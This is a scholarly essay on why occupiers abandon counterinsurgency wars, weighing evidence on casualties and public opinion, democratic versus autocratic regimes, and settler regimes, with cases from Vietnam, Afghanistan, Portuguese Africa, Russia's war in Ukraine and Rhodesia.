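The belief that democracies are impatient also draws on wars between states. Nakao's 2022 working version of *Democratic Victory and War Duration* lists 33 such wars that democracies fought between 1816 and 2007. Democracies won 20 of the 26 that lasted less than 18 months, or 77 per cent, but only 3 of the 7 longer ones, or 43 per cent. With so few long wars, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six if length made no difference.

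*Democratic victory and war duration* (Nakao 2026) first appeared online in June 2025, in the journal that had printed Wells's study. It uses game theory to examine why the pattern might occur and adds no new statistical test. One explanation relies on audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers for abandoning a public commitment. These costs are high at first, when citizens expect to win, and fall as they lose hope. A losing democracy is therefore slow to admit that it is losing, so the wars it loses are long. This resembles Linebarger and Enterline's explanation for futile interventions.

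The other explanation attributes the decline to soldiers who no longer expect to win and begin to avoid dangerous missions, which makes the army less effective and the democracy less likely to win. In this account a long war makes defeat more likely, whereas in the first the war is long because defeat is approaching. Nakao predicts from both accounts that democracies will favour fast manoeuvre, while autocracies will sometimes prefer attrition, so we cannot tell from the strategies states choose which account is right.

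Selection is a third possibility. Democracies tend to start wars that they expect to win quickly, so their long wars are mostly those in which the plan failed. Nakao's baseline model shows how confidence then declines. Neither side knows whether the democracy is really the stronger one, and an indecisive battle is more likely if it is not. After T indecisive battles, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

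P(stronger | T indecisive battles) = 1 / (1 + (P(weaker)/P(stronger)) × (w/s)^T)

Here P(stronger) and P(weaker) are the probabilities the democracy initially assigns to being the stronger or the weaker side, and s and w are the chances of an indecisive battle in each case.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a democracy begins 80 per cent confident of being stronger, that s is 0.7 and that w is 0.9. After six indecisive battles, its confidence falls to 47 per cent. It may then decide to stop fighting, even though its citizens' dislike of casualties has not changed.

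The model concerns wars between states, but guerrillas who avoid decisive battles could give an occupier the same kind of evidence. In the model of staying or leaving, that evidence would lower the occupier's estimate of p, the chance that the insurgents will collapse. An autocracy that drew the same inference would also have less reason to stay.

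## Whether casualties make democracies withdraw

Wells argues that democratic occupiers give up at lower casualty levels because deaths turn the public at home against the war, this opposition threatens the leaders, and the leaders pull out. Any of these steps can fail. The public may care more about winning than about losses, leaders may survive an unpopular war, and a leader under pressure may change how the army fights instead of bringing it home.

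### Casualties and public support

The classic evidence that casualties erode support is Mueller's 1973 book *War, Presidents and Public Opinion*, which compares polls from the Korean and Vietnam wars. Most of the polls asked whether the United States had made a mistake in going to war, and Mueller counted a "no" as support. In a passage that Miller (2007), in *John Mueller's "War, Presidents and Public Opinion"*, reprints, Mueller estimates that support fell by about 15 percentage points each time American casualties (killed, wounded and missing) grew tenfold. As a formula,

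support = a − 15 × log₁₀(casualties)

where a is a constant that sets the level.

Suppose support falls by 15 points with each tenfold increase in casualties, from 60 per cent at 1,000 to 45 per cent at 10,000 and 30 per cent at 100,000. Going from 1,000 casualties to 2,000 then reduces support by 4.5 points, but going from 10,000 to 11,000 reduces it by only 0.6. If Mueller is right, insurgents have most of their political effect early, and a war that has already gone on for years can continue with little further loss of public support.

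Miller objects that the same losses have very different effects in different wars. Mueller himself noted in 2005 that support for the Iraq war had fallen much faster per casualty than support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam. The Second World War killed far more Americans than any of these wars, but only 14 per cent of people polled in early 1944 expected to see entering it as a mistake. Even then, Mueller (2000) points out, 20 per cent would have accepted a peace that left Hitler in control of the territory he held, which still included France.

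Mueller's result also has a statistical problem. Total casualties can only rise, so they will correlate with anything that falls over the course of a war, whether or not one causes the other. Sidman and Norpoth (2012), in *Fighting to win*, reanalysed both wars with more polls and a method that can handle months without polls. They also allowed for the shocks of China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and the Tet offensive in Vietnam in 1968. The table gives their estimates of how much support changes when American deaths grow tenfold.

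| Analysis | Korea | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| Simple correlation | −20.5 points | −9.6 points |
| Allowing for opinion carrying over from month to month | −16.0 points | −9.2 points |
| Also allowing for the shock and a new president | +1.6 points | −3.6 points |

Sidman and Norpoth conclude that the casualty effect was largely spurious. The Korean data are too thin to support that. The 95 per cent confidence interval around the last estimate runs from about −27 to +30 points, which easily includes Mueller's figure. For Vietnam, the interval runs from about −7 to zero, so any separate effect of casualties was probably much smaller than Mueller thought. The share of Americans who supported the Vietnam War was the same in November 1967 as in November 1964, although more than 15,000 American soldiers died in between.

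Support fell by about 14 points in the long run after Tet. But Tet also began the deadliest year of the war for American troops, so an analysis that attributes the whole drop to the offensive may be including some of the drop that American deaths caused.

### Hope, trends and politicians

If the public turned against the Vietnam War because of Tet, it was probably because people stopped expecting to win. In a Gallup poll of February 1968, seven in ten of those who thought the United States was making progress supported the war, compared with two in ten of those who thought it was losing ground. More generally, Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler found in *Success Matters* (2005), using existing polls on Iraq and a series they designed, that people's tolerance for deaths depended on whether they thought the war was right and whether they thought it would succeed. Expected success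 mattered more.

Adam Berinsky and James Druckman objected that supporters of a war tend to think it is going well because they support it. A poll taken at one moment cannot rule this out.

Experiments avoid the problem by giving randomly chosen people different information. *The Multiple Effects of Casualties on Public Support for War* (Gartner 2008) reports six experiments with almost 3,000 subjects, three on Iraq and three on hypothetical interventions. Approval fell when recent casualties were higher, and also when they were rising. *War, casualties, and public opinion* (Gartner and Segura 1998), an earlier reanalysis of Mueller's data, had found that recent losses mattered in Korea and Vietnam while casualties were accelerating. People seem to use the trend to judge where the war is heading. This puts Gartner closer to Gelpi and his colleagues than to Mueller. However, a subject who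 reads about an imaginary war has much less other information than a citizen in a real one.

Berinsky doubts that most citizens weigh a war's costs against its benefits. His article *Assuming the Costs of War* (2007), which Good Authority's *Public opinion dynamics during wartime* summarises, uses data from the Second World War and Iraq to argue that people take their cue from politicians they trust. The public supports a war when the parties agree on it and splits along party lines when they don't. Americans' guesses about the number of soldiers killed in Iraq varied widely, and the accuracy of their guesses had almost no bearing on their opinion of the war.

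The Korean War is a poor fit for the theory that partisans take their cues on war from their party's leaders. President Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur in 1951 for demanding a wider war. When a survey that June asked which of them was right, Truman's fellow Democrats sided with MacArthur by five to four. Sidman and Norpoth also found no sign of the pattern the theory predicts, in which partisans who followed foreign affairs closely were more divided than those who did not.

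The best evidence that deaths themselves change public opinion comes from the war in Afghanistan. *Losing on the Home Front* (Fetzer, Souza and colleagues, 2024) uses surveys from nine countries with troops there between 2007 and 2011, with about 1,000 respondents per country in each round. Each round took several days or weeks, so by chance some people were interviewed just before a soldier from their country died and others just after. Each combat death in the previous week raised support for withdrawal by 0.8 percentage points, from a baseline of about 54 per cent.

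That effect cannot have been permanent. If it had been, fewer than 60 deaths would have made support for withdrawal unanimous, and Britain lost several hundred soldiers in Afghanistan. Fetzer and colleagues found that the effect was strongest in the first week, and they caution that their design does not measure long-run effects.

Accidental deaths had no detectable effect on opinion, although the loss of life was the same. Allies' combat deaths had a quarter to a third of the effect of a country's own. Both results suggest that people treat combat deaths partly as evidence that the war is going badly. But accidents may also have had less effect because newspapers wrote less about them. Publicity clearly mattered, since combat deaths no longer changed opinion when a major sports match pushed Afghanistan out of the news.

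The dispute has narrowed since Mueller's book but continues. Maxey (2025), in *Public Beliefs about the Role of Military Force*, treats the link between casualties and opinion as well established, but finds that the American public was not "casualty phobic" in Afghanistan or Iraq, and that its reaction to deaths depended on whether it thought the war was legitimate and winnable. Berinsky's view also remains current. Daniel (2026), in *America is used to hiding its wars. Trump is doing the opposite*, notes that the *New York Times* drew on it to explain American attitudes to the conflict in the Middle East.

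These accounts all have much the same practical implication for an insurgent. Killing soldiers weakens support for the war when it persuades the public or politicians that the war is failing, but the same number of deaths may achieve very little if the insurgents are visibly losing.

### What leaders do with unpopular wars

Truman's party lost the presidency in 1952 and Johnson's in 1968, both during unpopular wars. George W. Bush won re-election in 2004 despite the Iraq war, and Lincoln in 1864 and Roosevelt in 1944 won despite far heavier losses. Musgrave's *Iraq Casualties and GOP Vote Share* reviews research on Iraq and finds clear evidence that casualties damaged the standing of the president and legislators, mostly through local news and local races. It is much harder to show that casualties changed who won, because too few elections take place in wartime to isolate the war's effect.

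Presidents can also resist pressure to withdraw. Engelhardt writes that Johnson and Nixon could consistently rally the public behind what they did in Vietnam, whether they were escalating or withdrawing. Maxey describes how later administrations learned to make military deaths less visible and to rely on powers they had obtained while a war was popular. Congress authorised the use of force three days after the attacks of September 2001, and the government was still using that authorisation to justify operations in Syria in 2017.

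In Iraq, withdrawal lagged public opinion by about six years. By 2005, half of Americans thought the war was a mistake and a majority wanted a timetable for leaving. Bush sent more troops in 2007, and the last American forces left at the end of 2011.

Some of America's allies withdrew from Afghanistan sooner. The Dutch governing coalition collapsed in early 2010 over whether to stay, and Dutch combat troops left that summer after about two dozen deaths. François Hollande promised during the 2012 French presidential campaign to bring the troops home, and almost all of them left soon after he won. One dissatisfied party in a coalition government can force a decision on withdrawal, which a dissatisfied American voter cannot do. These countries also had less at stake, because they were in Afghanistan largely to support the United States and their departure did not mean losing the war.

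### Vietnam after 1968

By September 1969 only 32 per cent of Americans supported the war in Vietnam, yet American forces stayed until early 1973. More than 20,000 of the roughly 58,000 American deaths occurred after the start of 1969. If casualties made democracies withdraw quickly, the United States should have left years earlier.

Public opinion did affect how the United States fought. Johnson stopped escalating after Tet and opened negotiations. Nixon withdrew the ground troops in stages, handed their work to the South Vietnamese army and relied heavily on bombing. American troop numbers fell from about 540,000 in early 1969 to under 25,000 at the end of 1972, and annual American deaths from nearly 12,000 to under 1,000. Nixon won 49 of the 50 states in the November 1972 election, while the war was still going on.

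The pressure therefore reduced American casualties well before it ended American involvement. Nixon's victory is some evidence that voters objected to the deaths and lost interest once these declined, although his opponent was weak and a settlement seemed close. That explanation fits later events less well, because opposition to the war outlasted the casualties that helped to cause it. In the summer of 1973, when almost no Americans were dying in Indochina, Congress banned further combat there, and in 1975 the United States did not intervene as North Vietnam overran the South.

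Vietnam shows that casualties don't quickly or automatically make a democracy withdraw, but they could plausibly do so slowly. Without the draft and the deaths, Nixon would have had much less reason to bring the army home, and it is hard to see what else would have made him do it before a settlement. Domestic politics had also helped get the United States into the war. Johnson escalated in 1965 partly because he feared that abandoning South Vietnam would cause a backlash and wreck his social programmes.

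### Afghanistan in 2021

The American departure from Afghanistan is harder for the theory to explain, because American deaths had fallen years earlier. Close to 500 American soldiers died there in 2010, the worst year, but roughly 10 to 25 died each year between 2015 and 2020. By then Afghan soldiers and police did most of the fighting and died in far greater numbers. No American died in combat between the Trump administration's agreement with the Taliban in February 2020 and the last days of the evacuation, when a bomb at Kabul airport killed 13.

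The public did not force the decision to leave Afghanistan either. Maxey reports that Americans who considered the war a mistake were always a minority. When President Biden announced that all troops would leave by September 2021, 62 per cent approved, but many Americans had been sceptical of a rapid exit and few were thinking about Afghanistan.

A defender of the casualty explanation can point out that the Taliban had stopped attacking Americans because the agreement promised a US withdrawal. If Biden had kept troops in Afghanistan, attacks would probably have resumed and he might have had to send reinforcements. So expected casualties gave him a reason to leave even though current ones did not.

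This is a reasonable argument, but Biden's case for leaving rested just as much on the belief that further fighting would not change the outcome. In the model of staying or leaving, fewer casualties mean a lower yearly cost, c, so an occupier needs a smaller chance of success to justify another year. That may explain why the United States stayed so long after most of its troops had gone. An occupier will still leave once its estimate of p, the chance that the insurgents collapse, drops below even that lower threshold. Britain's withdrawal from Aden is similar. Engelhardt counts only 57 British soldiers killed there and attributes the decision to Britain's general economic problems.

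Afghanistan therefore shows that a democracy can abandon a war even when its current losses are not heavy. It also suggests that keeping losses low can prolong a war the occupier is not winning.

### Spending money instead of soldiers

If casualties hurt a government politically, it can try to fight with machines. In *The Myth of Military Myopia*, Caverley (2009) asks why democracies keep using artillery, aircraft and armour against insurgents when infantry who know the population would usually do better. Caverley argues that voters prefer the expensive equipment because other people pay for it, and disputes the common explanation that generals trained for conventional war fail to adapt.

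His mechanism is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears part of the cost. A draft spreads military service and the risk of death widely. Taxes fund equipment, and the rich pay more tax. The typical voter earns less than the average because a few very high incomes pull the average up. That voter therefore pays less than an equal share for a tank but may bear a full share of the risk in an infantry war.

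In an invented example, victory is worth 300 to every household, and the war costs 100 per household whether the army relies on infantry or firepower. The typical voter pays 70 per cent of the average tax. With infantry, the chance of victory is 30 per cent, and 80 of the 100 is military service, which falls equally on everyone. With firepower, the chance is 26 per cent, and 80 of the 100 is tax.

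| | Infantry | Firepower |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit per household | 90 | 78 |
| Cost to the average household | 100 | 100 |
| Cost to the typical voter | 94 | 76 |
| Net result for the average household | −10 | −22 |
| Net result for the typical voter | −4 | +2 |

The typical voter opposes a war fought with infantry but supports one fought with firepower, even though the second is less likely to succeed and worse for the country. *The Myth of Military Myopia* therefore treats a poor strategy as the result of democratic accountability working as it should. Merom expects heavy firepower to cause moral outrage at home, but Caverley expects most voters to keep approving of it.

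Johnson's conduct in Vietnam fits this well. He refused to call up the reserves in 1965, put off a tax increase until 1968 and allowed enormous use of firepower. Engelhardt agrees that the wish to save American lives led to excessive firepower, which alienated the Vietnamese, but adds that British-style restraint might have increased American deaths and ended public support sooner. American troops also faced large regular units that the British never met in Malaya.

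Individual opinions fit Caverley's theory less well. Mueller found no significant association between opposition to the wars in Korea and Vietnam and a person's own risk, or that of close relatives, of having to serve. Young people supported the wars more than old people did, but they should have supported them less if voters were weighing their own share of the burden. The theory can still hold if leaders merely expect voters to resent a draft, but it then depends on what leaders believe about the public.

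Casualty records offer some indirect support. In *Domestic Institutions and Wartime Casualties*, Horowitz, Simpson and Stam (2011) studied wars between states from 1815 to 2001 and found that volunteer armies suffered far fewer casualties than conscript ones, especially in democracies. They argue that governments are more careful with volunteers' lives because replacements are expensive to recruit and train, whereas governments can draft conscripts at below the market wage. They also found that democracies would bear very heavy losses when an autocracy attacked them and their survival was at stake.

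Democracies have also been fighting a larger share of the world's small wars. Caverley reports in *Democratic Militarism* that they took part in under 15 per cent of new international interventions between 1960 and 1989 and in 43 per cent between 2000 and 2009. This may be partly because these wars demand little of their voters, but the number of democracies also grew over those decades, and the United States became much freer to intervene after the Soviet collapse.

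### Drones and autonomous weapons

Armed drones keep their crews out of danger, so they come close to testing what happens when an occupier takes no casualties. In survey experiments for *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke described a possible military operation to Americans and varied how it would be carried out. Respondents were more willing to support an operation with drones than one with ground troops.

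Weapons that select their own targets are less popular, but the same motive affects opinions of them. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz found in two survey experiments that Americans' opposition to autonomous weapons depends on the circumstances. Respondents became much more willing to use these weapons when doing so would protect American troops. This is some evidence that people care about their own side's casualties, regardless of what the polls from Korea and Vietnam can show.

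People can still object to civilian deaths when their own soldiers are out of danger. Inkstick's *Do Civilian Deaths Reduce Support for the Pentagon?* describes six experiments by Roblin, two of them with nationally representative samples. Support for using force declined as civilian deaths went from accidental to foreseeable to intentional, and some of that concern persisted even when the strike was militarily effective. Reactions to real wars have been weaker. Maxey finds that civilian deaths had little effect on American support for the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, partly because, in Afghanistan, people believed the military was trying to avoid them.

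The American drone campaigns lasted long enough to show this in practice. The United States carried out more than 400 strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2018, and many others in Yemen and Somalia. Pew Research Center polls found that 56 per cent of Americans approved of drone strikes in early 2013 and 58 per cent in 2015. No protest movement comparable to that of the Vietnam years emerged, and no president visibly lost votes over the strikes.

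Most of the public pressure to stop disappeared, but lawyers, journalists, human rights groups and the Pakistani government still objected to civilian deaths and secrecy. In 2013 President Obama required near-certainty that a strike outside a war zone would harm no civilians. These critics influenced how often and how carefully the United States struck, but they did not end the campaigns.

The strikes did not defeat the insurgents either. They killed much of al-Qaeda's leadership, one of their main purposes, but the Pakistani Taliban survived the loss of three successive leaders to American drones. A strike killed the Afghan Taliban's leader in 2016, and the group took Kabul five years later. In Somalia, the Islamist group al-Shabaab was still fighting in 2025, fourteen years after the first drone strike there.

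One reason is that a drone can kill people but cannot police a town, settle a land dispute or protect an informer from the neighbours. The United States left that work to local governments, several of which were weak or unpopular. Its drone campaigns are therefore good evidence that a democracy will tolerate a long war in which none of its own soldiers die, but much weaker evidence about how well machines would do if they could also patrol and govern.

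## Occupiers with weak domestic audiences or nowhere to withdraw to

The drone campaigns took most of the public pressure off an elected government. An autocrat answers to fewer people, and a settler regime has no home country to return to. If strong occupiers lose because their voters are impatient or because they are free to leave, autocrats and settler regimes should have held on better than the democracies did.

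### The people who can remove an autocrat

Dictators can lose office over a war too. Jessica Weeks, a political scientist, argues in *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012) that some dictatorships have institutions that let insiders hold the leader responsible for foreign policy. She expects civilian insiders to be warier of force than the officers who surround a junta. In her account, only personalist regimes, in which one person controls appointments and the security services, have no effective domestic audience.

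Nikita Khrushchev did not control the Soviet secret police, so his colleagues could plot against him. They removed him in 1964 once they had the police on their side, and nearly all of them kept their posts. Under Stalin, who did control the police, sounding out a colleague about a plot could be fatal.

Weeks's 2014 book *Dictators at War and Peace* sorts dictatorships into four types.

| | Insiders can remove the leader | Insiders cannot |
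|---|---|---|
| Civilian leader | Machine (Soviet Union under Khrushchev) | Boss (Soviet Union under Stalin) |
| Military leader | Junta (Argentina in the early 1980s) | Strongman (Uganda under Idi Amin) |

Reiter, Downes and colleagues (2016) review the book and summarise its statistics in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 7*. Machines start military disputes about as often as democracies and are just as likely to win. Bosses and strongmen start more disputes and lose more of them, but they are far more likely to stay in office after a defeat. The data cover conflicts between states, so the results may not carry over to guerrilla wars, but they make it doubtful that rulers fight better when they answer to nobody.

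A domestic audience can also keep a ruler in a war. *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* argues that leaders concede more readily when the outcome has little effect on their hold on office and when losing office is not too dangerous. Democratic leaders' tenure depends relatively little on the outcome, while an autocrat who expects prison or death after a defeat has good reason to keep fighting. This seems to conflict with Weeks's finding that bosses and strongmen usually survive defeat, but both can be true if the danger falls mainly on autocrats whose colleagues can act against them.

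Alexander Downes, one of the book's reviewers, objects that the four types leave out civilian rulers who face a powerful army. Such a ruler may have more to fear from officers than from party colleagues, and the officers may want a more aggressive policy. Portugal had such a government, and its officers disagreed among themselves about what they wanted.

### Portugal's officers

The Portuguese dictatorship, under António de Oliveira Salazar and then Marcello Caetano, fought nationalist guerrillas in Angola from 1961, Guinea-Bissau from 1963 and Mozambique from 1964. *African Troops in the Portuguese Colonial Army, 1961-1974* (Borges Coelho, 2002) gives the army's figures for troops in the three territories.

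| Year | Troops from Portugal | Troops recruited locally | Local share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 40,422 | 9,000 | 18% |
| 1967 | 84,636 | 29,155 | 26% |
| 1970 | 81,294 | 39,406 | 33% |
| 1973 | 87,274 | 61,816 | 41% |

The contingent from Portugal doubled in six years and then almost stopped growing. After 1967, local recruits supplied more than nine-tenths of the increase in troops. Portugal was running short of young men because many emigrated to escape poverty or the draft. The desertion rate also rose from 11.6 to 20.9 per cent over the war. African soldiers were cheaper, and military planners noted that their deaths caused less of a stir. The dictatorship evidently worried about how the Portuguese public would react to casualties, even though it censored the newspapers.

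Local recruitment did much less to relieve the shortage of officers. The military academy produced 146 graduates in 1967 and only 40 in 1973. The army filled the gap with conscripts, many of them former students, and kept sending its remaining professional captains and majors back to Africa. Maxwell reports in *The Transition in Portugal* that some of them were facing a fifth two-year tour. Their pay was poor, and a separate class of staff officers, mostly from wealthier families, never had to fight.

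In 1973 the Portuguese government tried to keep experienced conscript officers with a decree that offered them a shortened academy course and counted their earlier service towards seniority. Promotion went strictly by seniority, so regular officers expected these men, whom they saw as amateurs, to overtake them. Skórzyński (2025) dates the resulting Captains' Movement to September 1973 and describes how a protest about the officers' treatment became a plan to end the wars. The government backed down on the decree in December, too late to stop the conspiracy.

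Fewer than 200 of about 1,600 middle-ranking officers belonged to the movement. On 25 April 1974 they brought down a 48-year-old dictatorship in less than a day, and Caetano could find only a few secret policemen to defend him. Crowds welcomed the soldiers, which made the coup hard to reverse, but no mass movement had caused it. Portugal left all three territories within nineteen months.

The regime had other troubles by then, including inflation above 30 per cent and an Arab oil boycott. But *The bloodless end of the Salazar regime, fifty years on* (2024), a review of four books on the revolution, reports that the books identify the African wars as its main cause.

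Caetano was not free to avoid the coup by withdrawing from Africa. In the early 1960s he had suggested turning the empire into a federation. When he succeeded Salazar in 1968, the president, Admiral Américo Tomás, told him that the defence of the colonies was not negotiable and that the armed forces would intervene if he thought otherwise. That threat kept him in the war until a different group of officers overthrew him for continuing it. Maxwell thinks Caetano was so alert to the danger from senior officers on the right that he missed the danger from the middle ranks.

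Mack was right that a long limited war could split a closed regime, but the technocrats he used as his main example, who preferred Europe to Africa, did not end the wars. The decisive split was in the army, between the people who directed the fighting and the captains who had to do it. The government had practically no voters to answer to, but it could not fight without these captains. Deaths seem to have mattered less to them than pay, promotion and years away from home.

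### The Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan

No coup or election forced the Soviet Union out of Afghanistan. It had invaded in December 1979, and Prospect's *Crushed ambitions* puts its force there at some 110,000 in the seventh year of the war. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in March 1985, soon wanted to leave. Informed Comment (2022) describes him reading to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, from the many letters that soldiers' mothers had sent to the Kremlin. News of the deaths thus reached the leadership even though no opposition party could campaign on them.

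The letters may have moved Gorbachev, or they may have been a convenient way to persuade his colleagues. His other argument was that the war was going nowhere. In *Politburo on Afghanistan*, notes from a meeting on 13 November 1986, his adviser Chernyaev records him complaining that everybody was getting used to the war. Gorbachev said some people were predicting another 20 or 30 years at this rate. In the model of staying or leaving, he had a low estimate of p, the yearly chance that the insurgents would collapse.

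Gorbachev also had other uses for the money and for his political capital. The Center for History and New Media describes the war as a constant drain on an already weak economy and counts the withdrawal among his reforms. This resembles Mack's account of a limited war competing with a government's other aims, except that here the leader himself decided against the war.

The Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan still took years. According to New Statesman's *Reviewing politics* (2009), Gorbachev repeatedly announced a firm decision to leave and then found reasons to wait, because he feared for Soviet prestige. The last troops left on 15 February 1989, after more than 15,000 Soviet deaths. Halliday's *Soviet foreign policymaking and the Afghanistan war*, which draws on declassified documents and interviews with officials, also describes a slow decision with several motives. The Politburo did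 not force Gorbachev to withdraw, and a leader without voters can decide for himself that a war is not worth continuing.

The Afghan government that the Soviets left behind survived until April 1992, a few months after Moscow stopped its aid, so the withdrawal was not an immediate military defeat. Vietnam, another one-party state, pulled its army out of Cambodia in 1989 after a decade of fighting the Khmer Rouge. *Evaluating Success in Counterinsurgency, 1804-2000* (Zhukov 2007) lists Portugal, the Soviet Union and Vietnam among the states that failed against insurgents despite an enormous material advantage. Vietnam's inclusion is debatable, since the government it had installed in Cambodia stayed in power.

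### East Timor and Western Sahara

Some autocracies do stay in the territory they occupy. *Concluding Conquest* (2017), a dissertation on why states end military occupations, counts 42 that began after the Second World War, 13 of which had not ended by 2014. It compares Indonesia's occupation of East Timor with Morocco's of Western Sahara. The two are comparable because both began in 1975, when an autocracy moved into a neighboring territory that Portugal or Spain was giving up, and both met an armed independence movement.

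Indonesia had reduced the Timorese guerrillas to a few hundred fighters by the 1990s, and they had no prospect of driving out its army. A truth commission later estimated that the conflict caused at least 102,800 deaths, most of them from hunger and illness, in a territory that had fewer than 700,000 people when it began. Indonesia left because of events in Jakarta rather than the guerrillas or the death toll. The Asian financial crisis left the government dependent on foreign lenders, and General Suharto resigned in May 1998 after three decades in power.

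His civilian successor, B. J. Habibie, offered the Timorese a vote, and 78.5 per cent chose independence in August 1999. Much of the army bitterly opposed this. Soldiers and the militias they had armed killed more than a thousand people and burned most of the territory's towns. Indonesia let in an Australian-led force that September only after heavy pressure from the United States and the lenders.

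Morocco's king, Hassan II, had survived attempted military coups in 1971 and 1972. The campaign for the Sahara kept his army busy far from the capital and gave him a cause that most of the opposition shared, so giving up the territory would have endangered the throne. During the 1980s Morocco built about 2,700 kilometres of sand walls, which kept the Algerian-backed independence movement, the Polisario Front, out of the most valuable land. A ceasefire in 1991 then made the occupation much easier to sustain. Low-level fighting resumed in 2020.

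Foreign governments have also treated the two occupiers differently. The United States recognised Moroccan sovereignty over Western Sahara in December 2020, and in October 2025 the UN Security Council endorsed Morocco's autonomy plan as the basis for negotiations.

Two cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most. They do show that autocracy alone does little to determine whether an occupier stays, because both occupiers were autocracies for over twenty years and Indonesia left only while its regime was breaking down. In the model's terms, Indonesia's yearly cost, c, rose sharply in 1998 and 1999, and the new leader valued keeping the territory less. Neither change has happened in Morocco, where the domestic audience is one of the king's reasons to stay.

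### Russian losses in Ukraine

Russia's invasion of Ukraine is good evidence of how many casualties one autocracy will accept, but it has been a mainly conventional war and so is weak evidence of how autocracies fare against guerrillas. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, estimated in January 2026 that Russia had suffered nearly 1.2 million casualties by the end of 2025, including as many as 325,000 dead. That upper estimate of deaths is about 0.23 per cent of the Russian population. The Soviet Union left Afghanistan after about 0.005 per cent of its population had died there, a share some forty times smaller.

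The Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, regularly found that more than 70 per cent of Russians supported the army's actions, although by 2025 about two-thirds also wanted peace talks. People may hide their opinions because Russia imprisons critics of the war. Philipp Chapkovski and Max Schaub tested this in 2022 by asking some respondents only how many statements on a list they agreed with, so that they didn't have to reveal their opinion of the war. This method put support at 53 per cent, compared with 68 per cent when respondents were asked directly. A good deal of the stated support was apparently insincere, but about half the respondents seemed to support the war.

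The Russian government has been careful not to lose this support. When it called up 300,000 reservists in September 2022, several hundred thousand people left the country. It then relied mainly on prisoners and volunteers, and some regions paid volunteers signing bonuses larger than the average annual wage. These soldiers came disproportionately from poorer places, and many better-off families in Moscow could treat the war as something other people had signed up for. Russia's high tolerance for casualties therefore depends partly on who the casualties are and on having the money to recruit replacements.

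The one serious revolt came from mercenaries of the Wagner company, who marched towards Moscow in June 2023 before their leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, called them back. He died in a plane crash two months later. In 2016 Reiter had suggested that Russian elites could restrain Vladimir Putin's aggression if they found a way to limit his power, but they had not found one by the 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

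The contrast with Afghanistan fits Weeks's argument, since Gorbachev needed the Politburo's support and Putin has no equivalent body to persuade. It also fits Wells's finding that autocratic occupiers give up at higher casualty levels than democratic ones. But Ukraine matters far more to Putin than Afghanistan did to any Soviet leader, and a moving front line offers more hope of victory than an endless guerrilla war. These higher stakes and better prospects could account for much of the difference between the two wars.

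### What a comparison with autocracies leaves out

Lyall's finding that regime type made no detectable difference is easy to misread as evidence that domestic audiences do not matter. Many of the autocracies in such a comparison have an audience of their own. To a first approximation, the comparison estimates

P(defeat | voters can punish the leader) − P(defeat | elites can punish the leader)

whereas the effect of having an audience at all would be

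P(defeat | someone can punish the leader) − P(defeat | nobody can)

If officers and party bosses can force a leader to quit a war about as effectively as voters can, there will be little difference between leaders who answer to voters and leaders who answer to those elites, however much both differ from leaders who answer to nobody.

Personalist regimes come closest to having no domestic audience, but the general category of autocracy also includes regimes whose rulers do have one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that rulers with any kind of audience lose 40 per cent of their wars against insurgents and personalist rulers lose 20 per cent. If a quarter of autocracies are personalist, autocracies as a group lose 35 per cent. A test with 84 pairs of wars would be too small to detect the 5-point gap between autocracies and democracies, even though removing the audience halved the rate of defeat.

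The true effect might equally run the other way, since Weeks's bosses and strongmen lost more of their interstate wars. Separating personalist occupiers from other autocracies would help to settle this, though there are few of them. Even those cases would not include a ruler who answers to nobody. Stalin himself needed soldiers and policemen to carry out his orders, and people too frightened to plot can still desert or do their work badly.

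### Mack's prediction about settlers

Settlers raise a different problem for the theory, because they live in the territory the occupier is thinking of leaving. Mack describes them as fiercely loyal to the home country until it seems about to desert them. They resist every move towards independence under majority rule, and if that fails they may try to break away and govern alone, as white Rhodesians did in 1965.

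If the settlers succeed, Mack argues, the war is no longer limited. Both sides live in the same country and fight for control of it, so the settlers' survival is at stake and the constraints on their use of force are "almost completely absent". He expected settlers to be in many ways a more formidable enemy than the far stronger home country. He therefore considered the task of the nationalist movements fighting Israel, Rhodesia and South Africa "extremely onerous". Israel is not a settler regime in the sense used here, because Jewish citizens are a majority within its pre-1967 borders.

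The prediction assumes that the settlers have no good alternative to fighting and that their determination can make up for the loss of a much larger country's army.

### Settlers who could leave

Algeria's million settlers never managed to break away from France. They depended on French soldiers, and when a group of generals rebelled in April 1961, most of the army, especially the conscripts, refused to follow. Extremists had formed the Secret Army Organisation (OAS) earlier that year, and they tried to wreck the peace with bombings and shootings that killed perhaps 2,000 people. The OAS showed as little restraint as Mack would have expected, but it was not formidable, and the French army spent its last months in Algeria hunting its members. Most of the settlers moved to France in 1962.

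Mack thought that the Portuguese in Africa might also try to seize power for themselves. In a footnote added late, he wrote that this threat had already disappeared in Mozambique as whites left for Portugal and South Africa, but that the outcome in Angola was still uncertain. The Angolan settlers soon left too, and by 1976 about half a million people from the former colonies had arrived in Portugal.

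These families lost their homes, their land and their place in society when they left, and many never forgave the governments that had abandoned them. But they could survive without winning, because they held French or Portuguese citizenship. Settlers can therefore lobby powerfully against withdrawal, as they did in Algiers in 1958, and still give up quickly once the home country's army will no longer protect them.

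### Rhodesia

Rhodesia is the best test of the prediction because the settlers there did set up their own state. In November 1965 Ian Smith's government declared independence from Britain, which responded with sanctions but no troops. Roughly 220,000 whites ruled about 4 million black Africans.

In the late 1960s, Rhodesian forces destroyed most of the small guerrilla groups that crossed the Zambezi river from Zambia. The war became serious in December 1972, when fighters of the Zimbabwe African National Union opened a campaign in the north-east from bases in Mozambique. China armed this movement, while the Soviet Union armed its Zambia-based rival, the Zimbabwe African People's Union.

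The Portuguese coup then led to Mozambique's independence, which left Rhodesia with another 1,200 kilometres of hostile border to defend. Maxwell argues that the end of Portuguese rule in Mozambique and Angola very soon made the white government's position untenable.

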